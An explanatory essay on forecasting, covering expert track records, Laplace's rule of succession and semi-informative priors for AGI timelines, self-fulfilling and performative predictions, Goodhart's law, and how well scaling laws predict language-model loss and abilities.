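Tetlock's early work found that expert accuracy falls towards chance about five years out, but the decline was small because accuracy was already close to chance for shorter forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy, experts' probabilities for one or two years ahead differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average and accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were 16 points and 13%. Very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published these results in 2005, so they provide almost no evidence about longer horizons.

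The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later tournament, had more encouraging results for forecasts about a year ahead. It measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. According to an unpublished report that Muehlhauser cites, ordinary forecasters scored roughly 0.5 a little over a year before questions closed. Superforecasters scored well above that, and were about as accurate then as they were four months before the close.

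Much longer forecasts can now be checked. The experts with the Brier score of 0.07 took part in one such study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. Border changes were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts reached only 0.86, though no group fell below 0.75 at any horizon.

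Accuracy doesn't fall at one fixed rate as the horizon lengthens. In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists' accuracy hardly fell, and their advantage over generalists grew with the horizon. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage, and accuracy fell faster. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation may be technical enough for expert knowledge to matter.

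These scores are impressive, but the researchers suspect that the questions were easier than those in other tournaments and that the forecasters may have been unusually good. Anyone who knew in 1988 that Pakistan was more likely than Portugal to build a bomb could rank many pairs of countries correctly. AUC also ignores calibration. If a forecaster halved all her probabilities, their ranking and her AUC would stay the same.

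For forecasting technology, the more important difference is that the bomb already existed. The forecasters had to predict which countries would copy a known device, and they could look at each country's reactors, enemies and alliances. Their position was closer to the MAUD committee's in 1941 than to Szilard's in 1933.

The choice of questions can hide how a forecast's time horizon affects its accuracy. Open Philanthropy scored 743 of its own staff's predictions, many of them about grants, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon. It notes that this result applies only to the forecasts its staff choose to make. People may attempt a distant forecast only when they think the answer is fairly clear.

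### Forecasting from failure alone

Suppose there is no trend to extend and no expert with a tested record. A forecaster may still know how long people have been trying to build something without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to turn this kind of record into a probability. If something has failed on all of n tries, his *rule of succession* puts the chance of success on the next try at

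1 / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every try has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first try p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It can be derived without calculus:

- Pick p as a random number between 0 and 1. For each try, pick another random number between 0 and 1, and call the try a success if its number is below p. Each try then succeeds with probability p, as required.
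- The first n tries all fail only if p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/(n + 1).
- The first n tries fail and the next one succeeds only if, among n + 2 random numbers, the newest is the smallest and p is the second smallest. The chance of that is 1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 1).
- Dividing this by the chance that the first n tries all fail leaves 1/(n + 2).

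AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without building AGI. If each year counts as one try, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of success in the next year. After n failed tries, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of success at some point in the next m tries. For AGI, that is 10/81, or 12%, over ten years and 50% over 71 years, which is about as long as the field has existed.

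The assumptions of Laplace's rule of succession are hard to accept for inventions. The rule gives the first try a 50% chance of success, so it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year. It also treats nothing as impossible. Inventors have been designing perpetual-motion machines for around 870 years, and the rule gives them a 10% chance of succeeding in the next century, even though physics shows that such machines can't work. Laplace applied the rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and noted that someone who understands why it rises should be much more confident than the count of past mornings suggests.

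### What counts as a try?

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix the rule in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. "Semi-informative" means the forecast uses this evidence and ignores everything else, including what AI systems can do.

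His main change was to replace the 50% chance on the first try with a lower figure, f. After n failures, the chance on the next try becomes

1 / (1/f + n)

Setting f = 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose f, Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and well-known mathematical conjectures. Counting each calendar year as a try, he chose a central value of 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 plausible. With f = 1/300 and 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.3%, a fifth of Laplace's figure.

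The start date also matters because it changes the number of past failures. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 for three possible starts. Two of these are 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on Charles Babbage's planned computer, and 2012, when deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, came to dominate image recognition research.

| Start of the count | Failed years | f = 1/2 (Laplace) | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
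|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 183 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 8% | 3% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1843 to 2012 multiplies the answer by almost eight. With f = 1/300, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected centuries of failure learns little from a few more decades of it. This is an advantage of Davidson's version, but it makes the answer depend heavily on f. The choice of f also depends partly on the start date. Someone who starts the count in 2012 presumably thinks that earlier researchers never had a serious chance, which is a reason to choose a higher f for the years since.

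The forecast can depend heavily on what counts as a try. After 70 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives about a 1.4% chance of success in the next year, whether a try is a year or a month. Counting tries by effort instead of time can make a large difference. Suppose AI researchers do as much work in the next ten years as they did in the previous 70. If a try is one year of one researcher's work, the next decade contains as many tries as the previous 70 years, and Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in that decade, compared with 12% if a try is a calendar year.

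Counting effort makes more sense than counting years, because ten thousand researchers should get further in a year than ten. But the early researchers may have solved the easy problems, in which case each new year of work achieves less. Davidson allowed for this by counting every 1% increase in the total effort so far as one try, and he made similar calculations for researchers' computing power. He combined these approaches into a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and thought reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

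That range is too wide for many decisions, and it depends on judgments about which cases are comparable, on which reasonable people could disagree. It is still useful for countering the claim that AGI deserves a negligible probability because nothing like it has ever happened. A long record of failure supports a low probability per year, but not one as low as one in a million. Forecasters can also start from the range and revise it using the evidence that Davidson left out.

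A forecaster who counts by effort must also predict the effort. In 1939 nobody could have known how many people would work on the atomic bomb, and the number depended partly on whether governments believed Szilard's warning.

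## What happens when people act on a forecast?

A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast about what people will do can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a forecast that a road will be clear can fill it with cars.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary American bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank is ruined. Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He added that whoever started the rumour will point to the failure as proof of having been right.

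He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", and most writers now call it self-defeating. For example, a forecast that a road will be clear can prove wrong because drivers who hear it switch to that road and congest it.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. But this exclusion left Black workers few ways to get a job except by replacing strikers. As evidence, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers had almost disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them.

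Evidence that a forecast fulfilled itself is rare, because such a forecast looks just like one that would have come true anyway. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that banks fail because they are insolvent as well as because depositors panic. He asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Researchers can sometimes test this with an experiment, for instance by telling teachers that some randomly chosen pupils have great potential and comparing those pupils' results with their classmates' at the end of the year. For bank failures, economic historians check how many they can predict from the banks' earlier finances, since panic is a plausible cause only of the rest.

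When a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, a good track record may not justify it. A newspaper whose warnings bring down every bank it names is perfectly calibrated, but its readers have learned nothing about which banks were sound.

### Can a published forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which nobody else hears, from public ones, which can alter events. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three concluded that a public forecast can allow for people's reaction to it and still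 come true.

Suppose the safety team at an AI company forecasts the chance that a new model will cause a serious accident in its first year (all numbers here are invented). The higher the forecast p that the team publishes, the more precautions the company takes. The risk after publication is

risk = 0.4 − 0.5p

with a minimum of zero. If the team keeps its forecast private, the risk stays at 40%, so 40% is the correct private forecast. It is a bad public one:

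| Published forecast | Risk after publication | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 points too high |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points too low |
| 30% | 25% | 5 points too high |
| 25% | 27.5% | 2.5 points too low |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | none |

A public forecast p is correct if it equals 0.4 − 0.5p. This gives 1.5p = 0.4, so the only correct forecast is p ≈ 0.267.

The general argument assumes only that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome is a risk, so it can't be below 0% or above 100%. The outcome minus the forecast is therefore zero or more when the forecast is 0%, and zero or less when the forecast is 100%. Because this difference changes without jumping, it must be zero at some forecast in that range, and that forecast is correct.

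Many real reactions do change abruptly, though. Suppose the company has a rule that it will halt the model's release if the published risk is 30% or more. If the team publishes 30% or more, the halt cuts the true risk to 5%. Otherwise, the release goes ahead and the true risk stays at 40%. So no number the team publishes can match the true risk. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a similar example, in which a forecaster who keeps changing the forecast to match the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

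The halt rule also undermines the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. A team that publishes exactly 30% triggers the halt, which lowers the risk to 5%, and can expect a score of (0.30 − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.11, where lower is better. Higher forecasts also trigger the halt but score worse because they are further from 5%. Forecasts under 30% leave the risk at 40% and have expected scores above 0.25. The team therefore gets its best expected score by publishing a forecast that it knows is six times the resulting risk.

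A less rigid rule would make a correct forecast possible again. Suppose the managers use their judgment, and the chance that they halt the release rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 25% to certainty at 35%. The team can then correctly publish a risk of about 28%. At that figure, the chance of a halt is about one in three, and since the risk is 40% without a halt and 5% with one, the overall risk is about 28%. But the team would have to know how the managers decide. It could also publish the 40% and 5% as two conditional forecasts, and both would be correct under either rule.

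Even if people's behavior changes abruptly at some threshold, a forecast can still be accurate when raising it makes the predicted event more likely. Suppose depositors empty a bank, causing it to fail, if someone they trust puts its chance of failure at 50% or more, and otherwise leave their money in. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would both come true, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, although the depositors would prefer 0%.

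The reply to Morgenstern established that a correct public forecast often exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) stresses that to find it, the forecaster has to know people's whole reaction in advance, including how far they will believe the forecast. If the AI company takes its safety team only half as seriously as the team expects, the risk is 0.4 − 0.25p. The team's forecast of 26.7% then leads to a risk of 33%, and the correct forecast would have been 32%.

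The problem can be worse in a whole economy. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies a model in which many people trade under uncertainty. It finds that a correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction relies on a very narrow class of data. Morgenstern was wrong to say that public forecasts must always fail, but the 1954 result helps a working forecaster much less than it first appears to.

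### Models that learn from their own effects

Forecasters who don't know the reaction in advance may be able to learn it by trial and error. Computer scientists took an interest in this because companies use machine-learning models to make huge numbers of forecasts about individuals. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the data shift, the usual response is to retrain the model on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues asked where this process ends up, and they distinguished two kinds of success:

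- A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear once people use it. Retraining would return the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error after its own effects on the data.

These sound alike but can differ, as in this example, which has the same structure as their case of a biased coin. A bank lends to two groups of equal size. If it treated them alike, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. A group's default rate rises 2 points for every 10 points the bank's forecast for that group is above 50%, and falls 2 points for every 10 points it is below. The bank's model always gives the two groups forecasts equally far from 50%, one above and one below. The table shows only the first group because the second mirrors it.

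| Model | Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, but its squared error is smaller because they push default rates away from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of gaining accuracy *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. In this case the bank would gain accuracy by driving more of the first group into default, so a low error isn't always desirable in a performative forecast.

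The stable model can also keep a bank from noticing that a better one exists. It looks like the best possible model on all the data the bank collects, because the model has influenced those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

Retraining does reach the stable model in this example. If the bank starts by forecasting 70% for the first group, 74% default. It then forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The next rate is 74.96%, and so on towards 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works whenever

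εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For a single forecast with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves less than the forecast. The AI company with a risk of 0.4 − 0.5p meets this condition because its risk moves half as far as the forecast, which is also why the errors in the earlier table halve at each step. If the risk were 0.7 − 1.5p instead, a forecast of 28% would still be correct, but a team that began at 30% and kept publishing the latest risk would not reach it. Its forecasts would go to 25%, 32.5%, 21% and 38%, and eventually swing between 0% and 70%.

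This is good news for forecasts that people repeat often and react to mildly. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a credit-scoring simulation with real financial records, but they had to assume how applicants would respond, so the simulation doesn't measure how sensitive real applicants are. The theory also assumes that the same model always provokes the same reaction, but people who have lived through several false alarms may stop listening. Trial and error also requires many attempts, which a forecaster of the first AGI won't get.

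Language models may be an unusual case of the same feedback, since developers can train new models on text that older ones generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects stability results of this kind to retraining language models. It also cites work on "model collapse", in which repeated training on generated text makes a model lose some of the variety in the original data.

### Patterns that break when someone uses them

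People's actions can make a forecast wrong even if they never hear it. In the 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the growth of the money supply, because money and prices had moved together in the past. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but he noticed that the ones chosen as targets seemed to break down most. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark, which he meant as a throwaway joke, became known as Goodhart's law.

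Chance could also explain his observation. Central banks presumably picked relationships that had fitted the past unusually well. Some of that fit was probably due to chance, so the relationships would have weakened even if nobody had relied on them. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that Goodhart's law instead covers genuine relationships that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

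AI offers a neat example. LM Arena is a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recount that Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversational style and that differed substantially from the version it released. A high rank had been some evidence of a good model, but it became weaker evidence once a company trained for the rank itself. (Their report for RAND, a research organisation, is open about the fact that language models drafted most of its text, which researchers then checked and revised.)

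In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. One explanation of the pattern is that unexpected inflation makes wages lag behind prices, so firms can afford to hire more people. If the government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages. Firms then have no reason to hire more, and the pattern disappears.

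Lucas argued that even if economists had measured the old pattern perfectly, the new policy would still have replaced it with another one. The policy is itself a structural break in the trend, caused by the person who uses the forecast. Lucas accepted that large economic models could be good at short-term forecasting, but argued that this had no bearing on whether they could compare policies. He concluded that simulations with them could, in principle, provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy.

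That conclusion is too strong as a rule for technology, because some of the relationships don't depend on anyone's expectations. The current that leaks through a thin layer of insulation is the same under every tax policy. But how many chips people buy, and how much companies spend on research, can change as soon as a government announces a subsidy.

### A forecast that became a plan

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that may have helped to make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues describe how, by the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association was using the law's original form, about transistor numbers, as the baseline for roadmaps that helped chip-makers, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Coordination matters because a new generation of chips needs new machines and materials at the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others.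 Moore himself said in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew that it would fall behind if it failed to keep the predicted pace.

The chip-makers knew they were helping to make the forecast come true, so their case differs from Merton's bank. Biggs calls a prophecy self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved mistake the cause of its fulfilment. The roadmap seems closer to a convention like driving on the left in Britain, which Biggs contrasts with self-fulfilling prophecies. That convention works because everyone expects it, and nobody mistakes it for a law of nature.

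It's hard to say how much difference the roadmap made. Moore's remark is an insider's impression, and the trend began decades before the Association published its roadmaps, so they can't have caused the early part of it. To apply Biggs's test, we would need to know how fast chips would have improved if the industry had expected a doubling every three years, and we have no way to observe that. Physics also limits what a plan can achieve, as Intel found when it aimed for 10 GHz.

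Moore's law may have been partly a plan. A trend that firms are trying to maintain may be steadier than one that nobody is watching, because firms that fall behind will spend more to catch up. But it depends on firms continuing to believe in it and pay for it. If they stop, the trend may break for reasons that a forecaster couldn't see in any chart of transistor counts.

### Forecasts that change the course of AI

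AI forecasts can affect their own outcomes in opposite directions. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed AI up, and also signal to governments that regulation is urgent. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. Sarma and colleagues don't measure these effects, so it isn't clear whether forecasting that AGI will arrive soon speeds up or delays its arrival.

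The feedback also makes some evidence less independent than it looks. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI as a useful signal because investors have their own money at stake. But suppose investors build data centres in response to a widely read forecast that AI will soon be very valuable. A forecaster who then cites the data centres as confirmation is partly counting the original forecast twice. The data centres are still evidence that AI companies will have more computing power, which may speed up progress, but they are much weaker evidence that the forecast's reasoning was sound.

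Forecasters can leave people's reactions out and forecast only the technology. They might say, for example, that AI will pass some test by a certain year if developers move as fast as is technically feasible. They then don't have to guess whether a company will pause training after an alarming incident or hold back a finished model. This can be a sensible division of labour, because engineers may know a lot about how fast AI could advance and very little about what boards and governments will decide.

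But readers often ignore the condition attached to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing the test by 2030 if development continues at full speed and a 20% chance if it slows seriously, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. The unconditional forecast is then 40%. Someone who plans around 60% has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that development won't slow, even though the forecast itself may lead people to slow it.

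The condition also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If no AI has passed the test by the end of 2030, the forecaster can point to a pause or delayed release and say that progress was slower than it could have been. A large industry will nearly always have had one. The forecaster should therefore say in advance what counts as a slowdown, for example a halt of at least three months in the largest training runs at two or more leading companies. The forecast would then still count as wrong if the only interruption was a two-week pause at one company.

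### Why "if" doesn't mean "because"

Decision-makers most need forecasts of what happens under different choices. Sarma and colleagues note that people who are told an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different investments or policies. But "what will happen if a company pauses?" can mean either what usually happens when companies pause or what pausing causes.

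Suppose 100 of 200 AI projects show alarming behaviour in tests. Developers pause 80 of those 100 and none of the others. Without a pause, an alarming project has a 40% chance of a serious accident and an ordinary one has a 4% chance. A pause halves the risk.

| Projects | Number | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, paused | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Alarming, not paused | 20 | 8 | 40% |
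| Ordinary, not paused | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| All paused | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| All not paused | 120 | 12 | 10% |

A forecaster who has seen only the totals will say that a project has a 20% chance of an accident if its developer pauses it and a 10% chance if not. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they will keep scoring well as long as developers choose which projects to pause in the same way. But developers paused these projects because they were more dangerous, so a company that reads the forecasts as advice will conclude that pausing doubles the risk, when pausing actually halves it. Scoring won't reveal the mistake, because a conditional forecast is scored only in the cases where its condition was met.

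Comparing only the alarming projects solves the problem in this example, but in real cases the developers may be reacting to something that outsiders can't see. The most reliable solution is to choose at random which projects to pause, but no company is likely to agree to that. The next best is to find an event that pushed people into a choice for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

The same problem affects Wright's law, since falling costs may cause some of the growth in output. The Second World War came close to an experiment, because the need to fight, rather than falling costs, led governments to order enormous numbers of aircraft and ships. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), a study of that period by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, attributes the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to a trend over time that would have continued without it.

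So higher output does seem to make things cheaper, but by less than the usual learning rate suggests. Wartime factories were unusual, and the half-and-half split may not apply to other products. If it did apply to solar modules, which have a learning rate of 26%, a subsidy that caused one extra doubling of output would cut the price by about 14%. Someone who only wants to predict the price could still use the 26% figure as long as output kept growing at its old pace.

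## Can the gains from a larger AI model be predicted before it is trained?

A developer planning a larger AI model has an easier forecasting problem than someone predicting the price of solar panels. Conditions are about as favourable as they get for a forecast about AI. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data, so it doesn't have to forecast either. It can train small models first, and because it sets their size, it can measure the effect of size rather than just a correlation. It finds out within months whether the forecast was right, and announcing the forecast doesn't affect how well the model learns.

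### What the developer predicts

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers cut the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability q to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(q), which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The training loss is the average loss over a huge number of tokens, and lower is better.

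A scaling law is a fitted formula for this loss. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

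For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

- Size penalty: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868, or 0.083.
- Data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517, or 0.163.
- Loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−1.94), about one in seven.

Hoffmann and colleagues picked those numbers to test a forecast. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had used an earlier scaling law to advise developers to put extra computation mostly into larger models. Gopher was a typical result, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model a quarter of the size can train on four times the data with the same computation. The new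 formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, worse than the 1.94 for the smaller model, because Gopher's low penalty for limited size (0.052) doesn't make up for its high penalty for limited data (0.251).

The team then trained the smaller model, called Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The prediction was an extrapolation, since the largest model used for the fit had about 16 billion parameters. But the result only confirmed which of two designs was better, and a formula with the wrong constants can still predict that correctly.

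### Good advice from a bad fit

Chinchilla's constants were in fact wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's size penalty | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's data penalty | 0.163 | 0.075 |
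| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two fits differ by only 2% for Chinchilla itself, but they give different estimates of how much further scaling would help. With 100 times the computation, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.81. According to the corrected formula, a model of any size could not achieve a loss that low.

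The published and corrected fits also imply different ways to split a training budget between model size and data. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller should leave the loss unchanged. Under the published fit, that swap would lower Chinchilla's size penalty by about 0.0003 but raise its data penalty by about 0.0005, so a smaller model with more data would be better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio under this fit is about 70 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected fit, both changes are about 0.0003, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is close to ideal. Two other methods used by Hoffmann's team also gave about 20.

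The main cause was that the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the fit worse. The early stopping made the constants look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the reported precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

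Better software doesn't fully solve this. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four sets of real training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data. Depending on the dataset, the equally good fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread reflects poor searching, because the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best available. But in an artificial dataset, the estimates from two fits that were both within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of about 75.

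These factors are so large partly because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling the computation from 100 to 200 times Chinchilla's would lower the loss by only 0.008. So a forecast of the loss can be within 0.01 of the true value while a forecast of the computation needed to reach that loss is off by more than a factor of two.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

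According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on computer code that was not in the training data shortly after the training run began. It used the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training, and fitted it to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the curve. But OpenAI withheld the model's size and the amount of computation, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

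The company also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is impressive, and OpenAI registered the coding predictions before training finished. But the method only works on problems that every smaller model can solve at least occasionally, so it couldn't have predicted an ability that the smaller models lacked. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

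### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. It calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In one test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times the computation, did better than chance.

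In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps mostly come from how researchers keep score. To see how this can happen, suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and mistakes are independent. Each tenfold increase in computation halves the error rate per step (all numbers here are invented):

| Computation | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
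| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

The error rate falls gradually, but someone who tested the two smallest models on 50 tasks each would probably see no successes, and would then see the fourth model succeed more than a third of the time. A forecaster who had measured the error rate on each step could have extended the pattern from 40% and 20% to 5%, and predicted the 36% success rate. Even this forecast is fragile, because if the error rate had only fallen to 7%, the success rate would have been 23%.

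Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, small models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jump on tasks that only require choosing one answer, which have no steps to give partial credit for. They also couldn't predict from the improving probabilities how large a model would have to be before its scores rose.

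The dispute is still open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the jumps in Schaeffer's own charts vanish when the scoring changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even on continuous measures, and says Schaeffer's team accepted that some genuine jumps might exist.

Even if a smooth measure lies behind every jump in performance, a forecaster has to find it before the jump and know how it translates into success on the whole task. Success on the whole task matters because a customer who wants a working program gets little from one with 19 correct steps out of 20.

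Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns 30% to the right answer and 25% to the closest wrong one, so it answers correctly. A larger model might assign them 35% and 40%, and so answer incorrectly even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

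### How often do test scores follow the loss?

Researchers call a model's performance on actual tasks "downstream" performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern.

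The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for such forecasts. Some of the irregularity may also come from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project. A test of common sense that had given erratic results in the first project scaled cleanly in the second, which had formatted the questions differently. A reading test showed no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer can fix problems like these, but it can't assume a task will scale regularly just because someone else found that it did.

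Even the loss can look unpredictable if the small experiments are careless. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much the model adjusts after each batch of data. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size produced no usable law, while 64 produced a rough one and 256 an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so the loss of a poorly tuned small model is little help in predicting the loss of a large one.

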